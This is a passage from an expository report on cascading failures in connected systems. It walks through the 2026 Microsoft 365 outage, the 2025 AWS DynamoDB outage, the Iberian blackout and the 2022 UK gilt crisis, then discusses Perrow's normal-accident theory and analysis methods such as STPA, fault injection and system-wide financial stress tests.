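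The two reports probably cover different companies and different outages, which could explain the gap. Both vendors also sell software for detecting and diagnosing outages, so they benefit if customers believe that downtime is expensive. Splunk also reports an average loss of $300 million a year across the 2,000 companies it covers. At its hourly rate, that would be about 333 hours of downtime per company. It is hard to believe that companies of that size are completely shut down for two weeks a year. The total makes more sense if it adds up the hours when any one of a company's many systems was down.

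Causes are also hard to compare. Splunk attributes about 30% of downtime events to cybersecurity problems, whereas Haranas reports that the major incidents of 2026 came mainly from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling failures. Both could be true, because a list of famous outages does not represent ordinary ones. Millward's list was ranked partly by how much the companies matter to technology resellers, and it includes a power failure in the US Virgin Islands. Such lists, like the count of metastable failures in public reports, are useful for finding cases to study but not for estimating rates.

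Lists can also make separate failures look connected. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) describes six large failures between 12 and 17 November 2026, at Microsoft, the payroll and personnel software company Workday, the US air traffic control system, United Airlines, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Apple. As far as anyone could tell, they were unrelated. Random events often come in clusters, and a columnist who picks out a bad week afterwards will find it striking. One of the failures did spread, as the trouble at Chase affected customers of other banks who were exchanging money with it.

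### Failures that never happened

All these records leave out failures that connections prevented. Suppose a company runs two data centres, each with half its customers, and each fails ten times in a decade. Failover keeps the customers online in 18 of the 20 cases. In the other two, the extra load brings down the surviving centre. The outage log contains two total failures, both spread through the link, and an investigator might reasonably recommend cutting it. But without the link, half the customers would have lost service 20 times, which is five times as much lost service.

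Links to the disaster area more than doubled the loss from the Japanese earthquake, but this estimate also leaves out what firms on both sides of those links gained from trading with one another in years without an earthquake.

Partial failures sometimes show how much prevention helped. When underground cable damage cut power in the Virgin Islands in March 2026, internet traffic through one local provider fell almost to zero. Traffic from the island of St Croix fell by only 40% because other providers were still working, as Millward reports. If those providers had carried all of the traffic, the people who compile lists of outages would probably not have noticed this one.

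## Four large failures followed step by step

Counts of outages rarely include the order of events. Without it, nobody can tell a cascade from a common-cause failure, or a helpful repair from a harmful one. Investigators have reconstructed the order for a few large failures, including one each in an email service, a cloud platform, a power grid and a bond market.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

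Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through a large group of servers that Microsoft calls the networking gateway. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows fix made only for those servers. It ran without trouble for more than three months, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's preliminary report. But the fix contained a defect that could freeze newer servers with many processor cores when they were busy. Microsoft had tested the fix on less powerful machines with fewer cores and different traffic, so the tests never triggered the freeze.

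The defect involved a lock, which makes parts of a program take turns using something they share. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that, according to a Microsoft executive, contention for a lock stopped the machines from responding. That would explain why the tests missed the defect, since more cores usually means more work waiting for the same lock.

About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved automatically onto the gateway that Exchange used, which Office Watch describes as a routine transfer. Nearly 14% of server capacity was already out of service, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more than usual for the same total load. Then North American customers reached their daily peak. Microsoft says the gateway could normally have handled all of this at once and failed only because of the defect.

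The outage began at 16:20 UTC, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. As servers froze, failover sent their traffic to working servers around the world, and many of those froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. To serve everyone, the remaining servers would have had to carry over five times their normal load. Microsoft had built barriers to keep a failure in one region from reaching others, but they failed, and the preliminary report gave no reason. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, names the failed containment system as a cause alongside the defect and the reduced capacity.

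The servers shared a defect that looks like a common cause, but it froze only servers under heavy load, and failover brought that load to servers that might otherwise have stayed below the danger level. If each region had kept its own traffic, North American customers would probably still have lost their email, but many customers elsewhere might not have. Instead, the outage reached 74 countries, Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

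Microsoft's first repairs did not help as much as it expected, according to a company statement collected in Tsai (2026), *Microsoft Outage*. When engineers restarted a server, the waiting traffic overloaded it. This resembles a metastable failure, except that the trigger was still present, because every restarted server still had the defect. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because this change was months old. Once engineers had found the defect, they had to restart each affected server, apply the update and restart it again. They began at 07:20 UTC on 13 November and brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia-Pacific and then Europe. Webmail was normal everywhere by 14:17, and the outage officially ended at 16:10.

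Two services that depended on Exchange, Teams and the file-sharing service SharePoint, moved their traffic off the gateway and partly recovered before email did. This probably helped Exchange too, by reducing the load on the gateway. Exchange itself could not move, "for scale reasons". Most Teams chats and meetings kept working, though calendars and search often did not. Most prompts to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, failed or timed out.

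Retries did much harm in the earlier examples but helped here. Microsoft extended Exchange's retry period for delayed messages to 48 hours, and all queued business email eventually arrived. A long retry period suits email because a message can wait in a queue, whereas a shopper at a checkout usually won't.

Microsoft published its final report on 20 November, replacing the preliminary one of 15 November. The account of the defect and its spread stayed the same, but Microsoft now attributed the missing capacity to planned maintenance rather than an unrelated fault the day before. A fault is partly bad luck, but Microsoft could have rescheduled maintenance after Teams traffic arrived on the gateway. Microsoft also conceded that some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, although the report's summary still says that no mail was lost. According to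 Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), which quotes the news site Neowin, customers got their first notice about 20 minutes after the widespread problems began. The outage also weakened security by delaying an automatic feature that removes malicious email after delivery.

The outage officially lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, Redmond (2026) measured nearly 18 hours for his own organisation. Both figures can be right because servers came back region by region.

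### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

Amazon published a summary of the outage that began in its Northern Virginia data centres late on 19 October 2025. Many services there rely on the DynamoDB database, which programs find by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. An automated component called the planner regularly writes a new list of addresses for the database, and another, the enactor, installs it. Three copies of the enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one stops.

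That night one enactor ran unusually slowly. It checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, a faster enactor installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. Relying on its outdated check, the slow enactor replaced the new list with its old one, and the fast enactor's clean-up then deleted that list while it was in use. At 11:48 pm Pacific time, DynamoDB's regional name stopped resolving to any address. The deletion also left the records in a state that no enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

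A single enactor would have had no other enactor to collide with, but a fault in it would have stopped all updates. Running three copies protected against that fault but made collisions possible, just as the hospital's extra generators protected against one kind of failure but added switching equipment that could itself fail.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but customers could not rent new virtual machines normally until 1:50 pm. About four fifths of the 14-hour disruption came after the first repair. The system that rents out the machines holds a lease on every physical server. A lease is a temporary record that the system must keep renewing, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When it returned, the system tried to renew them all at once. This took so long that leases timed out before the work was finished, which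 added more work to the queue. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse".

Amazon had no established procedure for this situation, and engineers tried several remedies without success. At 4:14 am they limited incoming requests and began restarting some of the computers that managed the leases, which emptied the queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28. Because of the limits, customers who asked for new machines were still often refused, but the system could finish work faster than it arrived.

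Restarting the machines then exposed a backlog in the network settings that each new machine needs, and some machines started without a working connection. Load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, run health checks and remove whatever fails them. They repeatedly removed healthy equipment that had not yet received its settings, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This reduced capacity and overloaded the health-check system. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the extra connection errors stopped.

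Health checks protect customers when a few machines are broken and the checks are right. Here the checks were wrong about many machines, so removing none of them was better than removing every machine that failed a check. Amazon later announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It also turned off the automated DNS system worldwide until it could fix the collision.

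### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within half a minute on 28 April 2025. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found in its 2026 final report that many factors combined to cause the blackout, including weak voltage control and power plants that disconnected themselves.

Between 12:03 and 12:22 local time, power flows on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators responded by reducing exports to France, connecting more lines inside Spain and changing how a direct-current link to France worked. These measures calmed the swings, but they also added to a second problem, high voltage. They spread less power over more lines, and a lightly loaded high-voltage line tends to raise the voltage around it.

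Power plants can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when their output fell and could not absorb more in response to rising voltage. Some conventional plants that were supposed to control voltage also absorbed less than the operator required.

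At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, which removed about 355 MW of generation. Around twenty seconds later, protective devices began disconnecting plants in several other provinces because the voltage at their connections was too high, and total losses soon reached about 2,000 MW. Each lost plant also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose for the remaining plants and more of them disconnected.

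The loss of generation lowered the grid's frequency, and automatic equipment cut off customers to bring supply and demand back into balance. This is the right response to a power shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France disconnected. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected, the grids of both countries had collapsed.

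Protective disconnection harmed the system that day, but it is hard to do without. High voltage can destroy transformers, and replacements may take many months to arrive. Portugal's transmission grid was running again by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by about 04:00, which would have been much harder with burnt-out equipment. The useful question is how high the voltage should go before a plant may disconnect. The Spanish government's investigation concluded that some plants disconnected while the voltage was still within the range they had to tolerate. Spain also ran its main grid at a higher voltage than most of its neighbours, which left a smaller margin before plants were allowed to disconnect.

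The lines to France disconnected automatically, which confined the blackout almost entirely to Spain and Portugal. Operators reconnected the first line from France about ten minutes after the collapse and the link to Morocco about twenty minutes after that. Power from both countries helped them restart the Spanish grid.

### The UK government bond crisis, September 2022

Gilts are UK government bonds, and their price falls when the interest rate that investors demand, the yield, rises. Pension schemes that have promised fixed benefits use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to hold more gilts than the schemes could otherwise afford. If yields fall, the cost of future pensions goes up, but so does the value of the gilts. Lenders hold the gilts as collateral (security for the loan) and ask for more collateral when the price drops.

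Suppose an LDI fund has £100 million of its own money, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of gilts. Yields on long-term gilts then rise by one percentage point, which might cut their price by a fifth. The gilts are now worth £240 million, which leaves the fund with £40 million after debt. It now owes five times its own money, up from twice. To return to the original ratio, it must collect £40 million from the pension schemes or sell £120 million of gilts.

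On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and yields on 30-year gilts rose by well over one percentage point within days. Large pension schemes could often send cash quickly to meet demands for collateral. The greatest trouble was in pooled funds, which serve many small schemes. The schemes' trustees needed time to decide, so the funds sold gilts instead. Since the funds all owned the same kind of bond, each sale pushed the price down for the others and brought new demands for collateral.

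In October 2022 the Bank of England's deputy governor, Jon Cunliffe, wrote to Parliament that fund managers had told the Bank several funds were about to owe more than they owned. This could have forced the sale of £50 billion of long-term gilts in a short time, in a market that traded about £12 billion a day. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day for 13 working days, and yields on 30-year gilts fell by more than a percentage point that day. It bought only £19.3 billion of the £65 billion possible under the original offer, and had sold it all by January 2023.

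Most of the pension schemes had enough wealth but lacked cash when lenders required it. Higher yields had reduced the cost of their promised pensions, often by more than their assets had lost. Each sale protected one fund and its lender but harmed every other holder of gilts. Bank of England researchers later estimated that the forced sales accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices.

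Regulators have since required LDI funds to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. If losses grew in proportion to the rise, the fund in the example would have run out of money after 1.7 points. It could survive a 2.5-point rise only by borrowing no more than its own £100 million. Borrowing less lowers the schemes' returns in ordinary years, because they must put more of their money into gilts and less into investments with higher returns.

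### What the local actions did

| Failure | What carried it | Action that made it spread | Action that limited it | Time it took to become severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Traffic on a shared gateway | Failover to working servers | Restarting repaired servers in batches | Under two hours |
| AWS | Dependence on one database | Mass lease renewals, removal of healthy equipment | Limiting requests, switching off automatic removal | Immediate at the database, hours elsewhere |
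| Iberian blackout | Grid voltage | Power plants disconnecting to protect themselves | Separation from France | 27 seconds |
| UK gilts | Price of gilts | Sales to repay lenders | Bank of England purchases | Five days |

The actions that spread these failures are all sensible responses to a small fault. It is good practice to send one broken server's traffic elsewhere, or to disconnect one plant from a dangerous voltage. These actions do harm when many parts of the system take them at once and the rest has little spare capacity, so a test of one server or one plant would show the protection working as designed.

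Microsoft and Amazon could limit their failures because their engineers controlled most of the parts. The gilt market had no owner, but the central bank could create money and was willing to buy gilts when nobody else would. A shoe shop's suppliers have no common owner and no similar institution to rescue them.

### Were these accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several minor faults combined in a way that the operators could not understand in time. He attributed such accidents to two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows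 another so quickly, with so little slack, that people cannot step in. Perrow expected any system with both properties to have such an accident sooner or later. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the system's nature, even if they are rare.

Perrow argues that better management cannot solve the problem because the two properties require opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures, since there is no time to improvise, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to depart from the procedure when something unexpected happens.

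A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. On carriers, rank decided most things in quiet periods, but during busy flight operations people deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck could halt a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and earned praise for reporting their own mistakes. The group concluded that these high-reliability organisations combined central control with local freedom, which Perrow had thought impossible.

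The Microsoft and Amazon outages match Perrow's description well. At Microsoft, a defect, a routine transfer, missing capacity and a daily peak caused the outage only in combination. At Amazon, two copies of the same program each followed their instructions and together erased an address. The Iberian blackout fits the theory less well, because Perrow's chart placed power grids among tightly coupled systems with fairly predictable interactions. Yet it was the first blackout in continental Europe in which rising voltage drove the cascade.

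The gilt crisis hardly fits. Anyone who knew how much the funds had borrowed could have worked out that a large rise in yields would force them to sell, and the Bank of England had examined the risks of such borrowing in 2018. The funds had kept too little headroom for a rise as large as the one that came.

It is also easy to name a change that would have prevented each failure. Microsoft could have tested on servers with more cores, and Amazon's enactor could have repeated its check just before it wrote. Spanish plants could have controlled voltage continuously, and the funds could have borrowed less. Perrow's defenders can answer that each repair leaves other combinations that nobody has thought of yet. That may be true, but then no single accident can count against the theory. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, also objected that Perrow gave no clear way to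 measure complexity or coupling, so critics suspect that people judge a system complex because it has had an accident.

The cases give the high-reliability school some support where people had time to act. Amazon's engineers had no procedure for the lease backlog but found a remedy in under two hours of careful trial and error, much as the Berkeley group would expect. In Spain, the final cascade lasted 27 seconds, too short for training or deference to expertise to help. The result depended on settings that plant owners and regulators had chosen long before.

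The reply is also limited because an aircraft carrier has one commander, one purpose and the option to send a landing aircraft around again, whereas LDI funds had many managers who answered to different clients. A fund that had adopted every practice of a high-reliability organisation would have protected its own clients better, but the other funds would still have sold.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory and the high-reliability view against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the high-reliability view to do better, since there had been no accidental nuclear war. But he found many false warnings and near-accidents in the records, some caused partly by safety measures, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. None of the near-accidents ended in a nuclear detonation, however, so a supporter of the high-reliability view could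 read the same records as evidence that the safeguards worked.

The four cases support only a weaker version of Perrow's claim. Operators can prevent particular accidents, but in a fast and complicated system they should not expect to have foreseen every combination of failures. It therefore makes sense to slow the spread of failures where the tradeoffs are acceptable, and Perrow also recommended looser coupling. Barriers between Microsoft's regions would have slowed the spread if they had worked.

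### Hindsight and the choice of cases

An investigator who knows how a failure ended can trace a clear path back to its start, but people working during the failure cannot. In the statements that Tsai collected, Microsoft first said that a core process on its servers was becoming overwhelmed. It then blamed a problem that made servers fail automated health checks, and later a problem from an earlier network upgrade that surfaced after a recent network change. It identified the July fix only afterwards. The early statements may have described real parts of the event, but an engineer on the evening of 12 November could not have known which part mattered.

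Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases of patient injury. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the injury was permanent, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower. Readers of an outage report may judge the same way. Moving Teams traffic onto the Exchange gateway looks reckless in an account of the outage, but would have looked like good practice if nothing had gone wrong.

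Amazon, Microsoft and the Bank of England were each involved in the events they described, so they also had an interest in how those events were explained. Microsoft's final report emphasises that operating conditions were normal, which puts the blame on a single defect and takes attention away from the lack of an alternative gateway for email. The ENTSO-E report is more independent because operators from outside the affected countries led the panel. Inside Spain, the grid operator blamed power companies for failing to control voltage, and the companies blamed the operator for scheduling too few plants that could do so.

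All four failures were also chosen because they were large and a local response made them worse. They prove that such responses sometimes do harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Like most outage records, the selection leaves out cases in which failover or protective disconnection worked.

Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, lists nine outages in the week of the Microsoft failure. Hochstein found no details of the cause for those at Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott, and little beyond a mention of a software bug for the one at JPMorgan Chase. The better explained ones sound like the cases above. At Workday, services at the backup site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases, and a new router may have set off the flood of connection attempts that saturated a US air traffic network. These examples are weak evidence that backups and retries cause most outages,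 because an engineer may find a dramatic interaction easier to explain than a dull mistake, and a company may be more willing to publish it.

Hochstein also notes reports that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had told Congress that the week's outages came from efforts to patch security flaws. Explicit reporting supported this common cause for only one of the nine failures in those six days, the NSA's own outage.

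Case studies would be more informative if they compared the day of the failure with similar days that ended well. Microsoft calls the transfer of Teams traffic normal, so it has presumably happened before. Listing the gateway's load and missing capacity on each earlier occasion would show how close the gateway had already come to freezing.

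## Methods for analysing a system as a whole

Microsoft could compare the day of its outage with earlier days without looking at anyone else's system. Studying one system separately like this is enough for many faults, and it usually takes much less work than studying all the systems together. In 1961 the social scientist Herbert Simon and the economist Albert Ando worked out conditions under which separate study gives nearly the right answer.

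### When separate study works

Simon and Ando called a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. They proved that in the short run each group behaves almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run the groups affect one another, but the details inside each group hardly matter, so an analyst can treat each group as one unit.

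Suppose four servers have a total of 160 jobs waiting, and new jobs arrive as fast as the servers finish old ones. A1 and A2 form one group, and B1 and B2 form another. Inside each group, software moves jobs from the busier server to the other, halving the gap between their queues every two minutes. Staff move jobs between the groups by hand, which halves the gap between the groups' averages every two hours.

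| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 and B2, each | Forecast for A1 that ignores group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 minutes | 59.5 | 58.3 | 21.1 | 60.6 |
| 2 hours | 50 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 8 hours | 41.3 | 41.3 | 38.8 | 60 |

The forecast that ignores group B is wrong by about one job after ten minutes and by 19 after eight hours. The initial division of group A's 120 jobs does not affect the figures from two hours onwards, even if A1 starts with all of them. The analyst therefore never needs a detailed model of the whole system, only a detailed model of each group for the first few minutes and a model with two numbers for the rest of the day.

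The approach fails if the slow link between groups speeds up. If failover did the staff's job and halved the gap between the groups every four minutes, A1 would have about 44 jobs after ten minutes, while forecasting each group separately would still give about 61. Microsoft's regions were probably close to independent on ordinary days, but that changed when failover began to move traffic between them. Simon and Ando assumed links of constant strength, so measurements from quiet days cannot show that groups will stay separate during a fault. It is more useful to ask how quickly a failure could spread between groups in the worst case, and whether anyone could respond in that time.

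### Failures in which no part breaks

Engineers often examine a system part by part. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the 1940s, analysts list every component, the ways it can fail and what would follow. Many score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiply the scores and deal with the highest first. A crash of a shoe shop's login service might score 8 × 3 × 2 = 48.

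This method is good for finding a component whose failure nobody has planned for. But it has no obvious way to represent the shoe shop's cascade, in which the payment and stock companies' systems both worked as designed. Testing one bank or one AI agent at a time has a similar gap, because it leaves out what the bank has in common with other banks and who reads the agent's output.

### STPA and the shoe shop

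Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on separately written programs, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method that starts from the harm to be prevented, not the system's individual parts. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or program gave the wrong instruction or failed to give the right one.

The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the conditions that lead to them, which Leveson calls hazards. For the shop, one loss is a day without sales, and the hazard is that the shop refuses orders while the warehouse has shoes. Another loss is that a customer pays and gets nothing, and the hazard is that the shop charges a card for a pair it has not reserved.

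The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller receives in return. The shop asks the stock company to hold a pair and the payment company to charge the card. The stock company decides when to end the hold. It learns that an order is complete when the payment company reports success.

The analyst then asks how each instruction could cause a hazard. The table applies STPA's four possibilities to the instruction to hold a pair.

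| Possibility | In the shop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction | The shop charges a card without a hold | Two customers pay for the last pair |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | A customer reloads the page and creates a second hold | One buyer ties up two pairs |
| It comes too early or too late | The hold starts after the charge | Another customer takes the pair in between |
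| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The hold continues after the payment company declines the card | The shop lists shoes it has as sold out |

In the last step, the analyst works out why each of these might happen. A hold on stock might remain after a payment is declined because the payment company reports only successful payments, so the stock company's software still treats the order as in progress. This would explain the shop's original cascade.

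One fix is to end every hold after 15 minutes, but the analyst should apply the same four steps to it. If the payment company spends 20 minutes trying to confirm a payment, the stock company may sell the pair to someone else before that payment goes through. A hold must therefore last longer than the longest payment attempt, which neither company would discover by testing only its own software.

### STPA compared with older methods

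Most studies that compare STPA with component-by-component methods favour it. The Electric Power Research Institute had teams apply several methods to a safety system at a nuclear plant. Leveson reports that only the STPA team found the scenario of a real incident that the analysts had not been told about. In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to train doors, car brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took beginners longer to carry out. In 2019, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's collision-avoidance system and found similar results.

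The last result may reflect the choice of system. A car's collision-avoidance system has a single designer and fairly few controllers, so a careful FMEA team can think of most interactions. STPA should have a larger advantage where separate organisations control parts of the same process, but these studies did not test that. They also counted hazards and requirements on paper, not accidents avoided.

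The shoe seller would have the most trouble drawing the diagram of who controls what, since the seller doesn't know how the stock company's software decides to end a hold. Large companies can draw more of their own diagrams. In 2024, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss described how Google's reliability engineers had begun to use STPA on the company's own services.

### Breaking software on purpose

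An owner who cannot draw a complete diagram of a system can instead use fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a failure, often in the live service, and observe the effects. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Before a test, the engineers choose one measure of the whole service's health, such as the number of customers who start a video each second. They then compare this measure between customers exposed to the fault and similar customers who are not.

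Netflix practised moving all its traffic out of one of Amazon's cloud regions. When Amazon's DynamoDB database failed in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption, which it credited to this practice. This is one company's account of one outage, but testing single servers could not have prepared Netflix in the same way.

Testing every combination of faults is impossible. Opening the Netflix app could involve about 100 services, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of failed services. Peter Alvaro and Netflix engineers wrote a program that traced how requests succeeded and tested only the combinations of faults that could block every route it knew of. In about 200 experiments, it found 11 failures that could have stopped customers from watching.

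Small experiments can also miss the overloads that matter most. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache answers 90% of the 2,000 requests that customers send, so 200 reach the database. Engineers switch off the cache for 1% of customers. The database now receives 218 requests a second, and the test succeeds. It would also succeed at 5%, but at 6% the database would exceed its limit, and with the cache off for everyone it would receive all 2,000 requests. A safe experiment therefore can't show how the service behaves under the overload that engineers fear, unless they combine it with the kind of models that Amazon uses to find tipping points.

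Fault injection is also usually limited to one company's systems. The shoe seller can simulate an outage at the payment company in the shop's own software, and might find that its pages freeze. But the seller is not allowed to shut down the payment company to see what ninety-nine other shops do.

### Playing firms' plans against one another

Regulators can't switch off a bank as an experiment, so they ask firms what they would do in a crisis. In an ordinary stress test, they ask banks or insurers one at a time and check whether each would survive. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) asked about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, how they would act in the same imaginary crisis, and then compared their answers. The Bank describes the exercise as the first of its kind in the world.

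The simulated crisis lasted ten working days. A geopolitical shock pushed gilt yields up by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the 2022 bond crisis, and a mid-sized hedge fund collapsed. Each firm calculated its daily losses and explained what it would sell, borrow or refuse to lend. The Bank added up the answers and estimated what firms outside the exercise would do. For a second round, it worsened conditions to reflect the first set of answers, told firms where their assumptions about others seemed wrong, and asked them to reconsider.

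Some of the most useful findings came from comparing two firms' answers, because a fund's plan and a bank's plan can each look sound to a regulator who reads it alone. More than half of the fund managers planned to meet at least some urgent cash needs with extra repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower hands over bonds and agrees to buy them back. The banks' answers showed that over a third of those managers had at least one fund that no bank in the exercise would have lent more to. Banks had the money, but after a hedge fund's collapse they did not want more exposure to other funds.

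The exercise also traced an unintended effect of the repairs made after 2022. The LDI funds that pension schemes use now hold much larger reserves, which covered the first demands for collateral in the scenario. A test of the LDI funds alone would probably have been reassuring. But the funds then asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to refill their reserves at once. To pay, many schemes sold corporate bonds, which are loans to companies, or withdrew money from funds that held them. With other firms also selling, sell orders for the safer sterling corporate bonds reached about £7.5 billion, in a market that typically trades £1 billion a day. Banks were willing to hold about £4 billion, and five of them accounted for 85% of that. The Bank concluded that buyers could suddenly become very hard to find.

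The reserves were still worth having. Firms in the scenario sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, compared with the £38 billion that pension schemes and LDI funds sold in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis, and the gilt market kept working. The Bank also found no sign that falling corporate bond prices would force large further sales. The reserves therefore seem to have prevented a spiral in the gilt market but moved a smaller problem to corporate bonds.

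Mismatched expectations were not always dangerous. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral from both. The median member's estimate of how much extra collateral it would have to provide was nine times the clearing house's own. Members had extrapolated from past crises, but the clearing houses' formulas already took those crises into account. After a long calm period, the same habit could lead members to expect too little.

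The results dated quickly because they were based on what firms owned on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds as a group were lending cash in the gilt repo market. A year later the funds had become large borrowers. The Bank estimated that a similar shock, combined with a 10% cut in banks' lending to them, could cause up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales, more than doubling the total. That could have reached the limit of what the banks were willing to buy. The Bank therefore treats the figures as less reliable than the patterns of behaviour behind them.

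A second exercise, on private markets such as lending to companies outside the banking system, is under way with 46 firms and assumes a severe global downturn, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported in October that the first round was nearly finished. The Bank of England plans to publish the final report in early 2027. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that the next exercise could cover turmoil caused by AI, since trading agents that respond alike could worsen a market fall.

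### Mapping who depends on whom

The organisers of an exercise need to know which firms matter before they can list the participants. For technology suppliers, authorities are still drawing up that list. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and described the results in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Most of the authorities collect data on how much financial firms use AI, but they define AI differently, and firms can usually choose whether to answer. Far fewer collect data on what could go wrong. Only a few ask how important an AI application is to the firm, and few monitor whether AI systems lead many firms to make the same trades.

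Suppose ten banks buy customer-service assistants from ten software companies, and all ten companies use the same AI model. A list of the banks' direct suppliers shows ten companies with 10% of the market each, but adding those companies' own suppliers shows that every assistant depends on one model. The Financial Stability Board calls this supply chain "layered" and notes that some technology companies provide both the model and the computers it runs on.

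The European Union has the most systematic map of dependence on shared suppliers. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts and the subcontractors behind critical functions. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that regulators used the registers to identify suppliers that many firms rely on and would find hard to replace, then let those suppliers respond. They designated 19 as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Regulators can now inspect these companies, demand information, recommend changes and in some circumstances impose penalties.

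OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future, but gave no date. The size of the AI companies' contracts with banks may understate their importance, because a bank can depend on a model it buys through another software company.

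In the UK, the Treasury chose Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first "critical third parties", and regulators began to oversee them on 13 July 2026. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, so the shoe shop would benefit only indirectly. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans. Lewis Silkin expects the Treasury to add more companies over time (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). British and EU regulators have also agreed to cooperate.

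Some evidence suggests that outside suppliers are the right place to look. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reports that the first annual summary of incidents under the EU rules attributed a third of technology failures to them. That figure does not show how many of the failures hit several firms at once, and failures of that kind are the reason for supervising a supplier directly. The other two thirds began elsewhere, and a firm may be able to prevent many of those by studying its own systems.

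A map could also show whether firms' backup plans are compatible. The European Central Bank advises financial firms to map their AI and cloud suppliers and arrange alternatives, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*. Suppose one supplier serves 60 banks, and a rival serves 40 and has room for 20 more. If all 60 banks name the rival as their backup, each plan looks reasonable on its own, but at most 20 can work at the same time. A regulator with all 60 plans could discover this conflict, which no single bank could see from its own plan.

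### Missing data, secrecy and shared mistakes

All of these methods work with incomplete information. The Bank's exercise covered over 90% of the market for LDI funds that use borrowed money, but its sample leaned towards large firms, and the Bank had to estimate how pension schemes outside the sample would respond. The figure for total corporate bond sales depends on those estimates, so it is less certain than the conflict between funds' plans and banks' plans, which came directly from participants' responses.

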